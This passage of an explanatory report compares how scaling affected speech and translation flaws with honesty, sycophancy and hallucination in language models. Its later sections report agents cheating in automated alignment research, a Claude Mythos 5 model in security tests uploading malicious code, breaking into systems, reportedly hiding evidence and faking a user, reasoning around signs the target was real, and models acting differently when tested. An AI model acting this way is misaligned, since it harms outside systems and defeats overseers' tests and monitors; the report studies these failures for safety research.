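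This does not mean that translation has become more biased since 2019, because Mekky and colleagues report gaps without accuracies, and a poor translator that nearly always writes the masculine also has a small gap. As a model improves, its gap may first grow as it learns to associate jobs with genders, and then shrink as it learns to follow the pronoun. The Llama and GPT results fit this explanation but do not confirm it. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason before answering, which may help it work out who a pronoun refers to, but Mekky and colleagues did not test this.

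Other comparisons by size give little sign that growth removes the preference for men. *FairTranslate* (2025), a test of translation from English into French, reports BLEU scores for men and women in ambiguous sentences:

| Model | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 36.7 | 41.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 34.1 | 38.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.7 | 43.0 | 4.3 |
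| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 44.5 | 50.7 | 6.2 |

The largest model gave the best translations for both groups but also had the largest difference between them. With COMET, a neural metric, the difference stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 points for all four models. *EuroGEST* (2025), which studies stereotypes in language models more broadly, compared five Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the same stereotypes were strongest in each.

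### Translating from a language without gender

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are gender-neutral. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and 14 of those systems also translate them into French. Because the Basque pronouns give no clue to gender, the translations show only which gender each system defaults to. Every system favored masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

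The systems often used masculine forms more than men's actual share of a job would predict. In the Basque Country, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but in Spanish the systems used the masculine form about 24 times as often as expected from employment figures. Nurses were the only group that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms.

Larger models followed the employment figures more closely. For Spanish, the correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine translations rose from 0.07 to 0.22 between the small and large Llama models, and from 0.27 to 0.41 between two versions of Latxa, a Llama model with extra training in Basque. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.49. Murillo and colleagues treat this as better alignment with reality. It also means that the larger models had learned more about which jobs women and men usually do, but even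 a model that matched the figures perfectly would still be guessing each individual's gender.

WinoMT's sentences follow templates, but the same default appears in translations of natural English. In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) had mBART and TowerInstruct translate sentences from an existing English–Italian collection and marked by hand where the English left a person's gender open. Both models overused the masculine. Even "I am happy" requires a choice in Italian between "contento" for a man and "contenta" for a woman.

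A system could handle ambiguous gender better if it recognized the ambiguity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) drew 128 translations of each sentence from two families of small translation models. Ideally, a model would nearly always produce the right gendered form when the pronoun is clear, and each form about half the time when it is not. Models that were accurate on the clear sentences were not necessarily less certain on the ambiguous ones. The paper did not test large language models, but its result supports treating errors on clear sentences and overconfidence on ambiguous ones as separate failures.

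### Fixes for text translation

The most direct remedy for a default gender is to show both forms and let the user choose. Google Translate began doing this for some translations in 2018. WinoMT scores only one translation per sentence, so it cannot measure the benefit. The system must also recognize which sentences are ambiguous, and results from Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty does not reliably identify them.

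When a translation system ignores evidence of gender in a sentence, developers can add that information themselves. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) describes labeling English words with the grammatical gender their translations should have, after a separate program works out whom each pronoun refers to. According to Rescigno and colleagues, the method significantly improved accuracy on WinoMT without lowering BLEU scores. It cannot help when the sentence gives no gender, because there is no correct label to add.

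Removing the association between occupation words and gender from a model's internal representations has helped less. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this method, accuracy on clear sentences changed by less than one percentage point in all four target languages, for example from 67.95% to 68.13% in Spanish. The method's effects on clear and ambiguous sentences were independent, so developers cannot assume that better translation of one kind will bring better translation of the other.

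Training on gender-neutral translations can greatly change a system's default pronoun. *Translate With Care* (2025) examines which English pronoun a system writes when either "he" or "she" would show bias. Google Translate wrote "he" in 75% of cases and "she" in 19%. On a smaller test set, GPT-4 used a neutral pronoun only 2.5% of the time, while a version of mBART with extra training for this task did so 93% of the time. Targeted examples therefore achieved what GPT-4's much larger general training had not. Neutral translation is fairly easy in English, which has "they", but in Spanish or Italian it often requires rewording the whole sentence.

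Simply asking for inclusive language is less dependable. In the *FairTranslate* tests, prompts intended to help made Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama write fewer feminine occupations, and neither produced any inclusive forms. Instruction tuning helped TowerInstruct, but *EuroGEST* reports that some instruction-tuned models showed more stereotyping than the models they were tuned from.

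Manna and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Beatrice Savoldi and colleagues when they describe most earlier fixes as only partly effective and hard to apply to large modern systems. Rescigno and colleagues cite the same survey when they say the problem remains unresolved despite better designs and greater use of context. The models in these tests are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may ignore pronouns less often. The newer models' gender defaults are less likely to have disappeared without a deliberate change.

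### Gender from the speaker's voice

Speech translators have the same problems with pronouns. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) used a spoken version of WinoMT to test systems in which one of four recognizers transcribes the speech and one of three language models translates the transcript. With Aya as the translator, the score for women was 18 to 19% below the score for men, whichever recognizer was used. With Gemma 3 it was about 26% below, and with Tower+, a model specialized for translation, it was 3 to 4% above. The bias evidently came from the language model. Among models that process speech directly, the shortfall for women ranged from 9% with Voxtral to 66% with Phi-4-Multimodal.

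Speech also contains a possible clue to gender that text lacks, the speaker's voice. When someone says "I have become a student", an Italian translation needs "diventato" for a man or "diventata" for a woman, and the English words don't indicate which. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how two kinds of speech translator make this choice in Spanish, French and Italian. Both were trained on the same recordings, in which about 70% of the relevant words were masculine.

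| Model | Correct for feminine words | Correct for masculine words |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77–81% | 91–94% |
| Conformer | 39–50% | 73–77% |

When the Transformer wrote a feminine form, that form was the rarer one in the training data in 86 to 92% of cases, so the model had not simply copied the more common form of each word. Without the audio, its decoder strongly favored the masculine, so the sound must have overridden that tendency. The researchers then hid small parts of the sound to see which ones changed the gender of the translation. The model relied on words such as "I" to connect the description to the speaker, and on cues spread across many frequencies more than on pitch alone. The two models' very different results show that training on the same recordings does not guarantee that a system will use the speaker's voice.

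Targeted training can strengthen this ability. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) note that developers often train speech translators on the output of text translators, which passes on the preference for the masculine. They used a language model to correct the training translations to match each speaker's gender, then trained the speech translator further on the corrected data. Results for female speakers improved by 70 percentage points over their original system and other large speech translators.

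However, a voice does not prove a person's gender. A system that relies on typical female vocal traits may choose the wrong grammatical form for a transgender speaker or a woman with a low voice, and higher average accuracy does not help the people the system misgenders. Conti and colleagues count both masculine defaults and assumptions based on voice as ways to misgender someone. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that models are more accurate when they capture gender-related differences between voices, but does not necessarily recommend using those differences to choose grammatical gender. Neither study could measure the harm to non-binary speakers, because both used only two gender categories.

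If this objection holds, even a perfect score on recordings of typical voices would not settle whether the system should guess gender at all. The Microsoft team built a version that can infer gender from the voice, use a gender specified in advance, or translate without inferring gender from the voice.

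## What the record suggests about alignment properties

As speech recognition and translation systems grew, they made far fewer errors in background noise and on unfamiliar recordings. They improved less on rare languages and disordered speech, and translation systems kept most of their tendency to default to masculine forms. Whether growth will improve an alignment property depends on which of these failures the property resembles.

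Three questions help separate the flaws that shrank from those that persisted: whether training rewards the right behavior, whether the data and tests contain the cases that fail, and whether failures become harder to see as models improve. Training penalizes every wrong word, and large collections contain plenty of noisy recordings, so conditions favored progress on noise. Training did little to discourage the masculine default in translation. The data and tests contained few of the cases that trigger invented text, which also became harder to spot as models improved.

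The same questions apply to language models, which have two main training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust its behavior, often by rewarding it for answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or for completing tasks. The table gives likely answers for honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and pursuing the user's intended goal.

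| Property | What training tends to reward | Cases that data and tests may lack | Why failures are hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Likely text, then answers that score well | Questions for which "I don't know" is the best answer | The person asking usually doesn't know the answer |
| Resisting sycophancy | Answers that people like | Users who are confident and wrong | The user already agrees with the answer |
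| Pursuing the intended goal | A high score on a task | Tasks with no solution inside the rules | Successful cheating looks like success |

Based on these answers, alignment properties have more in common with the masculine default and invented text than with noise. But developers can change what they reward and test, so the resemblance is only a reason to expect trouble, and measurements on language models are better evidence.

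### Falsehoods learned by imitation

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons language models give false answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14812 instead of 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. It also wrote that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because many people believe this and write it down. A larger model should be better at arithmetic, but it should also imitate common misconceptions more faithfully.

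To test this prediction, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and judged the answers of four families of models by hand. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully.

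Two features of the test exaggerate the decline. An answer counted as truthful if it said nothing false, so small models got credit for empty replies. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Lin and colleagues had also tried many of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the decline also appeared in models that were not used to choose the questions, and larger models did better on questions with the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them. Lin and colleagues concluded that training with goals other than imitating web text was more promising than scaling alone.

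Other researchers then looked for more cases of larger models doing worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest with prizes of up to $100,000 for important tasks of this kind. Entrants submitted examples, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. Because the organizers were looking for declines, the winning tasks can show that larger models sometimes do worse, but not how often.

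Some of the declines did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with size and then rose. When the prompt included one worked example, results on all the tasks became U-shaped or flat. A trend measured on small models may therefore reverse in larger ones, so extrapolating either improvements or declines calls for caution.

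More computation can also do harm after training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason longer before answering. It also notes earlier findings that larger models can use their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading clues.

### Safety scores that track capability

By 2024, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many tests of AI safety mostly measure general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to best separate the models from one another. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking on each safety test, after rescoring the tests so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means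 the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a misconception | 81.2% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the evidence given instead of a stereotype | 76.8% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
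| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the evidence is missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models were more accurate about what is true and what people consider moral, but they did not reliably behave better, and they were more sycophantic. The two BBQ results resemble the pattern in translation, where a system can improve at using gender clues without changing the gender it defaults to.

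The rise in TruthfulQA scores suggests that models repeat fewer misconceptions, but it is weak evidence that they are more honest. A model is truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match what it internally represents as true, so it can score higher just by learning more facts. Training on human feedback does not fully explain the rise, since the correlation was also 69.7% for models that had only been pretrained. The questions had been public for three years by then, and some of the answers may have entered the training data.

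Ren and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that human ratings cause sycophancy. The correlation between capability and sycophancy was almost as strong in models without chat training, at −65.6%. Ratings may still add to the problem, but larger models evidently learn from pretraining alone to go along with the user. People in ordinary text often agree with whoever they are talking to, so this could be another case of larger models imitating their training text more faithfully.

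The choice of measure matters here as much as it did for gaps between speakers. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. Calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, was only weakly related to accuracy. The Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with it. A developer who reported only the Brier score could present a more knowledgeable model as a better-calibrated one. Chat training increased calibration error by an average of 11.5%.

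These correlations are between models from different developers, which differ in data and training as well as size, so they can't show the effect of size alone. All the models are also now old.

### Fewer unanswered questions, more wrong answers

A model that can't answer a question correctly may give a wrong answer or avoid giving one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, counted these outcomes separately for 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM family. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, with 15 different wordings for each task. An invented example shows why the separate count matters:

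| Per 100 questions | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of failures | Correct answers as a share of those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 38% | 40% |
| Newer model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 95% | 61% |

The newer model is three times as accurate, and each answer it gives is more likely to be right. But it also gives more wrong answers in total, and its failures almost never come with a warning to the user.

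In the language models that Zhou and colleagues studied, correct answers increased with growth and post-training, while avoidance almost disappeared by GPT-4. In models without post-training, wrong answers became more common as training compute increased. Zhou and colleagues also compared nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models in which the two models differed only in post-training. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues note that developers had often penalized hedging and tried to build models that were never evasive.

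Much of the older models' avoidance was accidental, though. They often produced text that didn't answer the question, which protects the user from a false answer but is hardly a sign of caution. When post-trained models avoided a question, they were more likely to say they didn't know, but this improvement was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

In these tests, models that could solve hard problems still made mistakes on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. Models were also not much more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones. People asked to check the answers frequently accepted wrong ones. They were dependable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can verify the solution.

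The study is limited because most of its participants were not experts and its models date from 2020 to 2023, before developers commonly trained models to reason at length or use tools such as calculators. But the gap between accuracy and reliability has not entirely gone away. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A benchmark that ran each model only once would have ranked them among the best, much as a single training run can hide how far accent gaps vary by chance.

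### Forecasts and the incentive to guess

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted on Twitter that language models would largely stop hallucinating by 2025. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in New Delhi that the problem would be in a much better place within one and a half to two years. Suleyman's forecast was wrong. Altman's vaguer forecast came closer, since fabrication became less common, but models released in 2025 still invented answers to a large share of difficult factual questions.

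Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why the problem has been so persistent. Their argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do this task if we treat every statement to which it assigns a high enough probability as valid. If it can't tell valid statements from false ones, it will also generate false ones. Leaving out some small correction terms, the relation is

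share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

For facts that follow no pattern, such as an obscure person's birthday, a model that has not seen the answer can do no better than a coin flip at judging whether a statement is true. That 50% error rate implies that nearly everything it generates about such birthdays will be false. The researchers estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

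Adding training text helps with facts that then appear repeatedly, but it also introduces facts that appear only once. Raunak and colleagues made a similar point about rare phrases in translation. Fabrication isn't inevitable, though, because the result applies only to a model whose probabilities match its training text, and post-training can teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead of making up an answer.

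According to Kalai and colleagues, developers have little incentive to do this thoroughly, because the usual tests punish it. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. The researchers propose that each test question state a penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the average score from answering, where "I don't know" always scores zero:

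| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but if the penalty is 3 points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

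The team tested four models from late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and gives no answer if it judges the two replies to be inconsistent. The shares of wrong and missing answers below follow from the published scores, to within a point or two:

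| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company competing on accuracy would have reason not to use it. GPT-5 ranks well ahead of Claude on accuracy alone, even though it gave about 50% more wrong answers.

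These rates are much higher than users would see on everyday questions, and newer models may do better. The comparison can't show the effect of model size, because the companies don't disclose it. It does show that a large share of the wrong answers could have been avoided without a larger model, because they could be detected from inconsistency in the models' answers.

The models abstained more often when the instructions stated a penalty, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than always replying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how costly a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a test states a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation.

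### Automated repairs for ten known failures

If the main obstacle is what developers reward and test, targeted training should work as well for language models as training on recordings of disordered speech did for speech recognizers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims, overconfidence and exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce each one in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

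Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received scores on three to five safety tests. The agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model or use test questions for training. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability.

The scoring rewarded broad improvement. For each test, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. This mattered because methods developed on only one test did not carry over to others. Li and colleagues found the same problem with recognizers.

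For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases to longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the failure. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for every failure, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and therefore partly luck. Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than those that chose their own direction.

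In these experiments, a fixed model improved because someone measured a failure and changed the training, as with disordered speech and silence. Growth still contributed indirectly, because the agents that found the methods were large models. Supporters of scaling can argue that more capable models will speed up targeted repairs even if size alone does not remove the flaws.

However, the approach needs a good test for each failure, and some agents cheated. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, though they may have missed some. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

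### Models that game their grading

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, considers this kind of behavior a warning of much worse. He set out his concerns in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his argument that training rewards a model for scoring well, not for actually helping people, and that increasingly complex models are learning to game the grading. Understanding the grader's preferences better helps a model both to work honestly and to deceive, so larger models are not clearly more honest.

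Christiano's main example came from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A Claude model posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a task, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. According to Christiano, the model hid evidence of its actions, created a fake user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

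*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that better graders and fixes for known exploits should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. These odds are a personal judgment, and no trend in speech recognition or translation could confirm or refute them. There is more direct evidence for the narrower claim that capable models sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend.

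In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the exercises, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence that it had made an honest mistake, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

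Anthropic reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly.

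Differences between the models suggest that capability does not determine this behavior. An unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although it continued in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and the company found no sign that its existing exercises directly rewarded such reasoning.

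Anthropic's pre-release tests had a gap, much as speech benchmarks lacked silent audio. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

The incident was also hard to detect from the model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads this reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing real was at stake. In the company's tests, other monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

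Anthropic's findings don't support every part of Christiano's account. In the four incidents, the company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. It had not yet assessed the separate case involving a false identity. The company was also judging its own products, although it has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate.

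### Where the comparison breaks down

A person who listens carefully to a recording can usually write down the correct transcript. This reference may contain mistakes, as it did in the Switchboard tests, but others can check it against the recording. Honesty has no such reference, because even when testers know whether a statement is true, they can't directly observe whether the model represents it as true. When people can't do a task themselves, they may not even know whether the result is right. Hinton compares this to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult. The record of falling error rates comes from fields where measurement was comparatively easy, so it probably makes progress on alignment look easier than it is.

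A recognizer also has no goal beyond the transcript. When Whisper inserts a violent sentence, it does not then act to hide the error. A language model working as an agent takes a series of actions that can build on one another, so a rare failure can do far more damage than a rare wrong word. An average failure rate is a poor guide to such risks. Noise crafted by an attacker is a closer parallel to these risks than ordinary noise, since in both cases something searches for a system's weak point.

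Testing also differs, because a speech recognizer processes a benchmark recording exactly as it would process the same recording from a customer, while language models can pick up signs that they are being tested and may behave differently. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. In the simulated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be safer on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5. A better score could mean that a model behaves better or only that it has become better at recognizing tests, and the history of speech recognition doesn't show how to tell which.

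Other differences favor language models. Users can tell them in plain words to admit uncertainty or to disagree, but can't tell Whisper to stop inserting thanks to viewers in its transcripts. A more capable language model should understand such instructions better. Instructions don't always work, as the attempts to get inclusive translations showed, but the models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more when the instructions explained the penalty for an error.

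Post-training also lets developers change behavior directly and quickly. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied. The researchers caution that this result covers only those ten failures, not alignment as a whole. Developers can correct speech recognizers in similar ways, such as by training them on silence, but these corrections usually target one kind of error. Post-training can also add flaws, such as the increase in wrong answers and the worse calibration of chat models.

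The effect of growth is even harder to isolate for language models than for speech recognizers, because developers keep changing post-training as they enlarge their models. Two generations of a commercial chatbot may differ in size, data, human ratings, training tasks and safety exercises, and developers publish few of the details. The paired LLaMA and BLOOM models come closest to a controlled comparison, but they were tested for wrong and avoided answers, not sycophancy or cheating, and none is newer than 2023.
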